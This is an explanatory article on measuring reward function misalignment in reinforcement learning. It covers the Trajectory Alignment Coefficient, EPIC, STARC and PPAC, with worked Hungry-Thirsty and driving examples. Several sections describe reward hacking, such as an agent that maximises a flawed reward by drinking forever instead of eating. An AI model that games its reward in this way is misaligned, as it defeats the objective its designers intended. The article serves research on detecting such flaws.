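# Evaluating reward function misalignment across good and poor trajectories

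## How a reward function ranks behaviour, and when it is misaligned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. A person usually writes the reward function, which calculates those rewards, as a proxy for what they want done, such as winning a game or driving to a destination without hitting anyone. The function may not match that aim, and then an agent can earn more reward while getting worse at the task. One way to study this mismatch is to compare behaviours two at a time and look for pairs where the reward function ranks the worse one higher.

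### From rewards to rankings

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. A trajectory is one run of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

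G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of rewards in a run, averaged over all the runs the policy might produce. Individual rewards matter only through this sum, which is easy to forget when writing them. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a grid in which the agent should reach a goal square as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step works, because the return is then minus the time taken. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal, and 0 otherwise, fails though it looks just as sensible, because the agent can keep collecting reward forever by stepping back and forth without reaching the goal.

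A reward function and a discount factor together rank trajectories that begin in the same state from highest return to lowest. Expected return ranks policies in the same way, given how often each starting state occurs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a driving task. A safe drive has a return of 10, a car that stays parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. From best to worst, the ranking is therefore safe drive, risky policy, parked car, crash.

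The ranking depends on the discount factor, γ, as well as the rewards. Knox describes an agent that must choose between two loops, one that gives a reward of 1 immediately and another that gives a reward of 2 a step later. The first loop is better when γ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. Driving software often acts ten times a second. At that rate, a γ of 0.99 leaves a reward only 10% of its value after 22.9 seconds and 0.1% after 68.7 seconds, so a collision a minute away barely affects the ranking.

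Different reward values can also produce the same ranking, as when every reward is doubled. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if they differ only by any combination of a positive scaling factor, potential-based shaping (added reward that depends only on the change in some function of the state), and a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps its expected value the same. Any other difference changes the ranking of at least one pair of policies. Comparing the rankings that two reward functions produce is therefore much more useful than comparing their individual values.

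### Misalignment as disagreement between rankings

The stakeholder, the person whose wishes the agent should serve, also has a ranking. In the driving example, most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so their order is safe drive, parked car, risky policy, crash. The four options make six pairs, and the reward function's ranking matches the stakeholder's on five. The sixth is called a discordant pair because the two rankings put its members in opposite orders. Reward misalignment here means this kind of disagreement between the rankings given by the designed reward and the intended objective, and it comes in degrees.

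Some published reward functions are misaligned in this way, and not only in subtle cases. Knox compares a car that never leaves its parking place with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. If each stretch of progress earns +1 and the crash earns -1, a drive with four good stretches before the crash has a return of 3, and the parked car has a return of 0. Knox and his co-workers found nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed this comparison, and seven of them ranked the crash above the parked car.

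The definition assumes that the stakeholder has a consistent ranking and that some reward function could match it. Neither is guaranteed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, defines tasks in several ways, including as partial orderings over behaviours or over trajectories, and proves that rewards can express many of these tasks, but not all. Where no reward function fits the stakeholder's ranking, careful design cannot remove all disagreement between the two.

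### Why agreement on the best policy is not enough

A simple way to check for misalignment is to compare only the optimal policies of the designed reward and the objective. This is enough if only the best behaviour matters, but it doesn't test whether the two rank other behaviour in the same order.

One problem with this test is that it is easy to pass. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the desired one, but ranks none above another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also proves that for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. But a designer cannot always choose how the other policies are ranked. In a two-state environment with four deterministic policies, the same paper finds that any reward function giving three of them equal value must give the fourth that value too. Two reward functions that order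 policies the same way must share their optimal policies, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that two reward functions with the same optimal policies can order the rest differently.

Nearly everything an agent tries early in training is poor, so it learns mostly from how the reward function ranks poor behaviours. Suppose a second designer keeps the returns of 10 for a safe drive and −50 for a crash but gives the parked car −60 to discourage timid driving. Both designers' rewards rank the safe drive first. But a beginner that cannot yet complete a drive can only stay parked or crash, and the first reward steers it towards staying parked while the second steers it towards setting off and crashing.

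Muslimani and colleagues make this argument for online learning, where the agent learns while doing the real task and its performance over its whole lifetime counts. The argument is weaker when the agent trains in a simulator, where crashes have no real consequences, and the algorithm reliably finds the optimum. A reward function could then get the bottom of the ranking badly wrong without doing any harm, so the number of discordant pairs doesn't by itself measure the damage.

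### The Hungry-Thirsty grid world

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one small test environment, which is also the running example here. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced it as a 6 by 6 grid in which the agent acts without interruption. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) changed it to runs of 200 steps, mostly on a 4 by 4 grid, and Muslimani and colleagues kept that smaller version.

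Food is in one randomly chosen corner of the grid and water is in another, and walls block some of the moves between squares. On each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that is not thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, which takes ten steps on average. The agent is hungry on every step unless it ate on the previous step.

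The intended objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. This number also defines trajectory quality, so a run with 80 such steps is good and a run with 5 is poor, whatever return the designed reward gives them. Under the best policy, the agent moves back and forth between the two corners, eating until it is thirsty and then going for water. Muslimani and colleagues computed that this policy averages about 96.31 non-hungry steps, with most of the remaining steps spent travelling.

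A reward function in this environment is four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each condition the agent can be in:

- a: hungry and thirsty
- b: hungry only
- c: thirsty only
- d: neither

The objective can be written in this form as [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives a reward of 1 for every non-hungry step, regardless of thirst or location. A designer has very little room for error in this form, so the errors people do make are more informative.

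### Thirst as a means

The objective does not include thirst, which matters only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. A designer still has a reason to reward drinking, because an agent that acts at random eats late and rarely, and a small bonus for drinking gives it something to learn from sooner.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty. Every function that beat the best of those ignoring thirst also penalised it. The useful range was narrow, though. Other functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but scored badly because it ate too seldom. Functions that gave zero reward except when the agent was not hungry also did very poorly, even though they match the objective. The suspected cause was weak exploration. An aligned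 reward function is therefore not necessarily easy to learn from, although Booth and colleagues report that every algorithm available in their version of the task could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1].

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an environment with three states to show what happens when a reward function assigns too much reward to a means to an end. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and then to a goal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state and waits again. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. If the designer assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal, the agent receives M/20 on every step it stays there, but going to the goal yields M only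 once per long wait. When the wait is long enough, staying gives the higher average reward. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

Their theorem covers only this toy case, and they say a more general one is still to come. They name two features that make misalignment likely: a high-reward state that the agent cannot visit often, and a valuable state that gives no reward but that the agent can visit often. The water corner fits the second description well, because an agent can stand there and drink for all 200 steps.

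### Reward hacking

One practitioner in a study by Booth and colleagues submitted the reward function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Its optimal policy is to drink forever, even though the rewards for individual conditions look reasonable: being neither hungry nor thirsty earns the most, and being both earns the least.

Two invented runs show how this happens. In the first, the agent stays at the water. In the second, it goes back and forth between water and food, somewhat clumsily. For simplicity, the sums omit discounting.

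| Condition | Reward per step | Steps in the drinking run | Steps in the commuting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 18 | 60 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 182 | 100 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0 | 36 |
| **Return** | | **36.6** | **4.6** |
| **Non-hungry steps** | | **0** | **40** |

The reward function ranks the drinking run far above the commuting run, and the objective ranks them the other way round. All runs last 200 steps, so adding the same constant to all four numbers would change no ranking. The misranking therefore comes from the gaps between the numbers, not from the positive sign of the 0.3. For a hungry agent, this function makes thirst reduce the reward by 1.3 per step, while eating gains an agent without thirst only 0.7. In the best function that Singh and colleagues found, the corresponding gaps are 0.04 and 0.51. With a thirst penalty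 that large, a trip to the food is not worth the risk, because the agent may become thirsty far from the water and lose reward on every step of the walk back.

Such behaviour is reward hacking, which means reaching a high return under the designed reward through behaviour that is poor by the intended objective. Misalignment is a property of two rankings and exists before any agent has trained. Hacking also requires an agent that finds the flaw and exploits it, so a reward function may contain discordant pairs that no agent ever encounters. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) likewise lists reward hacking and preference misalignment as separate failures, each with its own remedy.

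### Three questions for a designer

The designer of a reward function first has to measure how well it is aligned. Nobody can rank every possible trajectory, so the designer needs a score computed from a few runs that a person can compare. One such score is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues, which ranges from −1 to 1. The designer also needs to know where the errors lie. A single score does not show whether a reward function confuses good runs with slightly better ones or bad runs with terrible ones, and there is little direct evidence on which error is more common in designed rewards. Finally, the designer has to work out which numbers in the reward function to change and whether changing them would affect what the agent learns.

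## Scoring a reward function against a preference ordering

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares a stakeholder's ranking of a set of behaviours with their ranking by return under the reward function. Muslimani and colleagues based the calculation on Kendall's tau-b, a statistic for comparing two rankings that may contain ties. It requires only someone's preferences, not a true reward function, while most alternatives require more information.

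### Counting pairs

The stakeholder first compares behaviours two at a time, and for each pair either prefers one or calls them equal. The behaviours can be single trajectories or probability distributions over trajectories, such as the runs that a policy would produce. The designer then takes the same pairs and checks which member has the higher return, or the higher expected return in the case of a distribution. Four counts summarise the result:

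- P is the number of concordant pairs, which the reward and the stakeholder put in the same order.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs.
- X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that only the stakeholder ties.

The score is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Without ties, the denominator is the number of pairs, and the score is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there are as many concordant pairs as discordant ones.

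In the denominator, P + Q + X₀ is the number of pairs on which the stakeholder has a definite preference, and P + Q + Y₀ is the number to which the reward function gives different returns. A pair tied in only one of the two orderings adds nothing to the numerator but enlarges one factor of the denominator, so it pulls the score towards 0. A pair tied in both appears in none of the counts. If the reward function gives every behaviour the same return, as the all-zero reward function does, then P, Q and Y₀ are all 0 and the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

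The stakeholder doesn't have to compare every possible pair. Suppose they prefer A to C and B to C but never compare A with B. If the reward ranks A above C but C above B, one pair is concordant and one is discordant, so the score is 0. The method assumes that the stakeholder's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes that the stated preferences are accurate, so a careless ranking gives a misleading score.

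### The driving example

In the driving example, the risky policy and the parked car are the only discordant pair of the six. The other five pairs are concordant and there are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or about 0.67.

The rows below show how the score changes with the returns. In every row, the stakeholder's order is still safe drive, parked car, risky policy, crash, with no ties, so Y₀ is 0. Only the first row is from Muslimani and colleagues.

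| Safe drive | Parked car | Crash | Risky policy | P | Q | X₀ | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | −80 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Making the crash penalty harsher doesn't change the score until the penalty reaches −90, where the risky policy and the parked car tie. Any harsher penalty gives a perfect score. The reward in the last row gives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. It ranks the risky policy above the parked car and gives a parked car and a wreck the same reward.

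In this example, only comparisons with the risky policy expose the error in a reward with a crash penalty of −50. Without that policy, the reward ranks the remaining three behaviours correctly and scores 1. Rankings of outcomes that are certain show that a crash is worse than staying parked, but not how much risk of a crash is acceptable for a good drive. A designer who asks the stakeholder only about single runs can therefore miss this kind of error.

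### Which changes leave the score alone

A useful score should not depend on changes to the reward function that make no difference to the ranking. One such change is potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

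The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next one. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains:

G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

Two trajectories that start in the same state lose the same amount of return, so their order doesn't change. For a distribution over trajectories, expected return falls by the average of Φ(s₀) over the starting states, which is the same for two distributions if they have the same distribution of starting states.

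The guarantee fails when the starting states differ. Suppose a run from state A has a return of 5 and a run from state B has a return of 3. Setting Φ(A) = 4 and Φ(B) = 0 changes the returns to 1 and 3, which reverses the order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two trajectory distributions with different start-state distributions. They construct a potential that is higher on the states where the preferred distribution is more likely to start, and high enough to push its expected return below the other's. TAC is therefore invariant to all potential-based shaping if and only if both members of every compared pair share a start-state distribution. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues fixed the agent's starting square and the positions of the food and water when they collected Hungry-Thirsty runs for people to rank.

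The score also does not change if every reward r is replaced by αr + β, with α > 0. The return G of each endless run becomes αG + β/(1 − γ), so the runs keep the same ranking.

Both theorems assume infinite runs, but practical runs end. If a run stops after T steps, shaping leaves an extra term in the return, γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on the final state. Hungry-Thirsty runs stop after 200 steps, so with γ = 0.99, about 13% of the final state's potential stays in the return (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). That could reverse the order of two runs whose returns are close.

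Rescaling rewards by adding a constant can reverse the ranking of runs that differ in length. In the earlier grid, if the reward is −1 per step and the run ends at the goal, adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step. The slowest run then ranks first, and the score against a stakeholder who wants speed falls from 1 to −1. This drop is correct because the added constant changes what the agent should do to maximize reward.

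TAC can also penalise a harmless change to the reward function. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the reward is 1 either way. Changing the reward to 2 for one state and 0 for the other leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. But it changes the returns of single runs, depending on which state they reach, so it can change a score computed from those returns. Comparing policies by their expected returns avoids the problem.

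### Training an agent and watching it

The usual way to evaluate a reward function is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method. It needs a learning algorithm, an environment to train in, and some way to judge the policy's behaviour. It can be slow, and it can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

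A good reward function can fail the test because training went badly. One of the reward functions that Muslimani and colleagues used was [0, 0, 10, 10], which is the Hungry-Thirsty objective multiplied by ten. They trained agents on it with three algorithms and a range of settings. The agents averaged 49.7 non-hungry steps, with a standard deviation of 34.3, while the best policy averages about 96. A designer who trained only one agent could easily reject a sound reward function because of an unlucky run.

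A bad reward function can also pass a check of the agent's behavior. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, which the user ranks A, B, C. A reward function that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A, so nobody watching would notice a problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

The result can also depend on which policy is evaluated. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of a method that learns a reward function and a policy together from demonstrations. The policies learned alongside the rewards averaged true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable on the paths the original policies took and poor elsewhere.

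TAC requires no training and doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, but it can't show whether an agent will learn from the reward. Researchers who propose replacements for the rollout method still tend to check them against trained agents. Muslimani and colleagues did so in their user study, where they defined the better of two reward functions as the one whose agents performed better.

### Distances to a known reward

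If the true reward function is available, one can measure how far a candidate is from it without training anything. Subtracting one function from the other does not work, because doubling every reward creates a large difference without changing behaviour. Gleave and colleagues addressed this with Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which has two steps.

EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that potential-based shaping cannot alter:

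C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The formula takes the reward for a transition, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the new state s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 5, the first term and the subtracted average both fall by 5, so the changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any remaining constant.

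The second step compares the two rewritten functions on transitions sampled from what Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between their values, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when the functions rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling the rewards does not change the distance.

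A small EPIC distance also comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the true return lost by following the candidate's optimal policy instead of the truly optimal one. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K grows when the sample under-represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is loose. K cannot be below 1, so with a γ of 0.99 the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward.

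The choice of sample can matter more than the formula. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matches the true reward in the maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because neither often went near the spot. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two. An agent trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4. TAC has the same weakness, since a set of runs that never visits the spot contains no discordant pairs.

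EPIC can also misjudge rewards learned from data. Because it draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where a learned reward function can return almost anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, which replaces these draws with transitions from a model of the environment. In a robot-arm task, policies trained on one learned reward had an average true return of 82.3, and policies trained on another had 32.8. On transitions from random actions, EPIC gave the worse reward a slightly smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. But DARD needs an accurate model, and it becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby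 transitions have almost the same reward.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance puts each reward function in a standard form, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The standard form removes the effects of shaping and, unlike EPIC, of redistributing reward among possible next states. The STARC distance is therefore 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, whereas the EPIC distance between such functions can be positive.

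STARC distances also reflect how much true return a candidate reward function's worst ranking error could lose, which TAC ignores because it only counts wrongly ordered pairs. When the candidate ranks two policies in the wrong order, choosing the one it ranks higher loses some true return. The worst-case regret is the largest such loss, as a share of the full range of possible returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds this regret from above and below, up to constant factors.

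In small, randomly generated environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret, counting only optimal policies, was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. This is a modest improvement. The theory is hard to apply in larger environments, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. In a robot-arm task, they estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at about 0.9, when the correct value was 0. They suspect this happened because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the result. The estimates still ranked the four tested rewards in the expected order.

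The larger obstacle for a designer is that all three distances need the true reward. It is known in Hungry-Thirsty because the creators wrote down the objective. A driving company that knew its true reward could simply train on it. Gleave and colleagues accept that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest using EPIC to group rewards learned by different methods, assuming that a large group is more likely to be right. That may help with learned rewards, but several designers writing rewards by hand can easily make the same mistake.

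### Yes-or-no tests

A much simpler check is to pick two behaviours whose correct order is obvious and see whether the reward function gives the better one a higher return. The earlier comparison between a parked car and one that crashes halfway comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The check needs only two returns and amounts to TAC with a single pair, so the score is 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

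A failure on such a pair is informative, because hardly any stakeholder would defend the reward function's ranking. A pass means little, because a reward function can rank the parked car above a guaranteed crash and still rank driving with a one-in-ten chance of crashing above staying parked, as in the driving example.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) uses a more systematic yes-or-no test. It treats a human's reward function, which may be implicit, as the ground truth and looks for a short set of questions that can classify an agent as aligned or misaligned within a chosen error tolerance. The questions can concern the agent's rewards, values, preferences or actions. The result shows whether the agent's behaviour is good enough, which suits someone deciding whether to deploy it. Someone revising a reward function needs to know whether the latest version is better than the previous one,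 and the test can't show this when both versions fail.

### Ranking a sequence of policies

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a scoring method that generates its own intermediate behaviours. Its input is pairs of runs from the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected. The method uses the preferred runs to estimate how valuable each action is if an expert takes over afterwards. It then trains a policy to copy the rejected runs and improves that policy step by step towards the expert. In theory, each policy in the sequence is better than the one before.

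The candidate reward function ranks these policies by estimated return from each starting state. The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) is the average Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which the method produced the policies. Like TAC, it ranges from −1 to 1 and can be computed without the true reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on a grid task, in which an agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach a goal, and on a simulated running robot. They started from the true reward and made versions that added harmless shaping, a small bonus for an unrelated second goal, or a large bonus for that goal. They also included an uninformative reward, which was constant in the grid task and random for the robot. The TAC scores were the same in both tasks.

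| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid | PPAC, robot | STARC distance, grid | STARC distance, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Small second-goal bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Large second-goal bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Uninformative | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 | 1.60 | 1.89 |

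The STARC results show the same difficulty with sampling that Skalse and colleagues had. The shaped reward should be at distance 0 from the true reward, but for the robot its computed distance is larger than that of the reward with a small second-goal bonus.

TAC looks even worse, because it gives a perfect score to a reward that substantially diverts the agent from its task. Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences are too coarse to separate good reward functions from mediocre ones, but their set-up supports a narrower conclusion. All the runs they used came from two policies, an expert and a half-trained version of it, so a reward function only had to rank the expert's runs higher to score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that differ in kind, because a narrow set can miss errors elsewhere. A ranking of five policies is itself a set of ten pairwise preferences.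 If Wang and colleagues had computed TAC from the same sequences of policies as PPAC, the flawed rewards would also have scored below 1, because any error in a ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order. PPAC's advantage seems to come from the intermediate policies and not from the way it compares rankings.

Those policies are still useful because they save the stakeholder from ranking many runs by hand. However, they rely on the assumption that the preferred runs come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. With few runs, the estimate of the expert's values becomes unreliable, and the sequence may no longer improve at every step. All the policies also lie on a path from the rejected behaviour to the expert's, so they may never include a strange way of earning reward that is far from that path. Wang and colleagues regard a high score as evidence only about the behaviour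 that the supplied runs cover.

### What one score leaves out

TAC gives every pair the same weight. In the driving example, the reward with a crash penalty of −50 scores 0.67, and safe driving is still optimal under it. If the safe drive instead returns 10, the parked car 12 and the crash −200, the risky policy is worth −11. One pair of six is again discordant, so the score is still 0.67, but this time the pair is the parked car and the safe drive, and an agent that optimises this reward stays parked.

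The score also doesn't measure the size of an error. A crash penalty of −89 gets the same score as −50, although it is almost large enough to rank the risky policy below the parked car. A penalty of −91 gets a perfect score of 1, but only barely, since the risky policy is then worth −0.1. If the chance of a crash were 9% instead of 10%, the policy would be worth 0.91 and would again beat the parked car. A stakeholder who finds a 9% chance of a crash just as unacceptable couldn't tell this from the score.

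The score also doesn't show where in the ranking the errors are. Suppose a stakeholder ranks four poor, four middling and four good runs without ties. The twelve runs make 66 pairs, and only six of those pairs compare two poor runs. A reward function that gets those six wrong and the other 60 right scores (60 − 6)/66, or 0.82. It would also score 0.82 if it reversed the order of the four good runs instead. Separate scores for poor, middling and good runs would distinguish the two cases.

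## Choosing trajectories and dividing them by quality

Scoring poor, middling and good runs separately requires enough runs of each kind. The sample also limits which errors a designer can find. If every agent in a set of Hungry-Thirsty runs moves back and forth between food and water, no score computed from that set can reveal that the reward function gives a higher return for standing at the water.

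The choice of pairs made a large difference in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a delivery van on a grid and learned reward functions from the answers. With the first batch of pairs alone, the most common learning method led to worse driving than random movement. The researchers chose a second batch differently, solely to help that learning method, and with enough data from both batches it always led to near-optimal driving. The second batch also added data, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole improvement.

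### Sources of trajectories

Taking random actions is the easiest way to generate trajectories. For tests with artificial preferences, Knox and colleagues made each clip by taking three random actions from a random starting square. The random starting squares spread the clips across the grid. In whole Hungry-Thirsty runs, however, a random agent seldom eats in 200 steps, so nearly all of its runs would be poor and few would fall in the higher quality bands.

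Demonstrations, by contrast, tend to lack poor trajectories. A skilled person produces good runs and perhaps a few mediocre ones, but is unlikely to spend 200 steps drinking unless asked to. Muslimani and colleagues suggest using human demonstrations and agents trained to copy them, but they tested neither source.

Trajectories can also come from a policy newly trained on the reward function under evaluation. This is the most direct way to look for reward hacking, since training searches for runs with a high designed return. One reward function in the study by Muslimani and colleagues was [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0], which is five times the earlier drinking reward except in the "thirsty only" condition. Agents trained on it averaged 1.2 non-hungry steps, with a standard deviation of 0.6. One of those runs would probably form a discordant pair with an ordinary commuting run, but comparing the runs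 with each other would reveal little because they are all about equally bad.

This source takes as many resources as the rollout method. The sample also changes with each revision, so a designer can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better reward function or from easier pairs. Muslimani and colleagues add that designers who judge rewards this way may overfit them to one algorithm or one version of the environment.

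Partly trained agents offer a wider range of quality, since the same agent produces poor runs early in training and better ones later. The reward used to train them matters, because an agent half-trained on the task metric does badly only because it has not yet learned the task, while one trained on a flawed reward may do badly because it has learned something else, such as drinking. If the low band contains only runs of the first kind, a reward function that is easy to hack could still score highly. Muslimani and colleagues say in their main text that they partly trained agents on different reward functions, but their appendix says that they used the task metric as the reward.

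A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed set of runs from partly trained agents, so that scores are comparable between revisions, and to add a few runs from each newly trained policy to look for reward hacking. The designer should report the scores with and without the added runs.

### A sample of twelve runs

For their user study, Muslimani and colleagues divided runs by the number of non-hungry steps:

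- low: 1 to under 30
- medium: 30 to under 60
- high: 60 or more

They turned off random exploration before recording the runs, then picked four at random from each band. The best policy averages about 96 non-hungry steps, so even the high band includes runs that fall well short of it. Their appendix lists only eleven of the twelve results: 1, 6, 9 and 29 in the low band; 43, 56 and 56 in the medium band; and 66, 68, 74 and 90 in the high band.

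They also tested whether so few runs are enough. They used 54 reward functions, 31 from people in the study by Booth and colleagues and 23 that were additions or variants. They computed each function's TAC on a small set of runs and on 1,200 runs, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings of the functions agreed. They repeated this 50 times for each set size. The last column below converts tau into the approximate share of pairs of reward functions that the small set puts in the wrong order, taking the order from 1,200 runs as correct and ignoring ties.

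| Runs in the set | Average correlation | Standard deviation | Reward functions in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 10% of pairs |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

Twelve runs are enough to separate a good reward function from a very bad one, but not to choose reliably between two similar ones. Going from 12 to 25 runs removes more than half of the errors, and going to 100 removes most of the rest. However, ranking 100 runs is much more work for the person doing it, because sorting 12 runs takes about 30 comparisons, while sorting 100 can take more than 500.

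The test's small sets and its set of 1,200 came from the same sampling method, so both lack any behaviour the method never produces. The task metric ranked the runs, so the results include no human error. The results also apply only to the overall score in one small environment. Muslimani and colleagues did not report or test scores for single bands, which use far fewer pairs.

### Scores within and between bands

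Trajectories must be sorted into quality bands by the intended objective. Sorting them by designed return would put the earlier drinking run in a higher band than the commuting run, so the bands would repeat the error they are meant to reveal.

A within-band score is the TAC computed only from pairs in which both runs belong to the same band. A between-band score uses only pairs whose runs belong to different bands. In the twelve-run sample, 18 of the 66 pairs are within bands, six in each, and 48 are between bands, 16 for each combination of two bands. Without ties, the overall score is the average of the separate scores, weighted by the number of pairs:

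TAC = (6 × low + 6 × medium + 6 × high + 48 × between) / 66

The next table applies this formula to four invented reward functions.

| Error in the reward function | Low | Medium | High | Between | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the order of the low runs | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Reverses the order of the high runs | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Orders runs at random within every band (average result) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
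| Ranks every low run above every medium run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The within-band scores separate the first two functions, which the overall score cannot do. The third distinguishes runs only by band, yet its overall score averages 0.73. A fairly high overall score may therefore mean only that the reward function separates good runs from bad ones. That could be enough to reject a bad policy, but it does not reliably help a beginner move from terrible runs to poor ones.

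Scores from bands of four runs are coarse, because one wrong pair out of six lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. Four runs can be in 24 orders, of which one has no wrong pairs and three have one. A reward function that ordered the runs at random would therefore score at least 0.67 one time in six. Its scores would have a standard deviation of 0.49 with four runs in the band and 0.13 with thirty. To claim that a designed reward fails mostly on poor trajectories, a researcher needs many more runs per band than the twelve-run recipe provides.

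### The narrow-range problem

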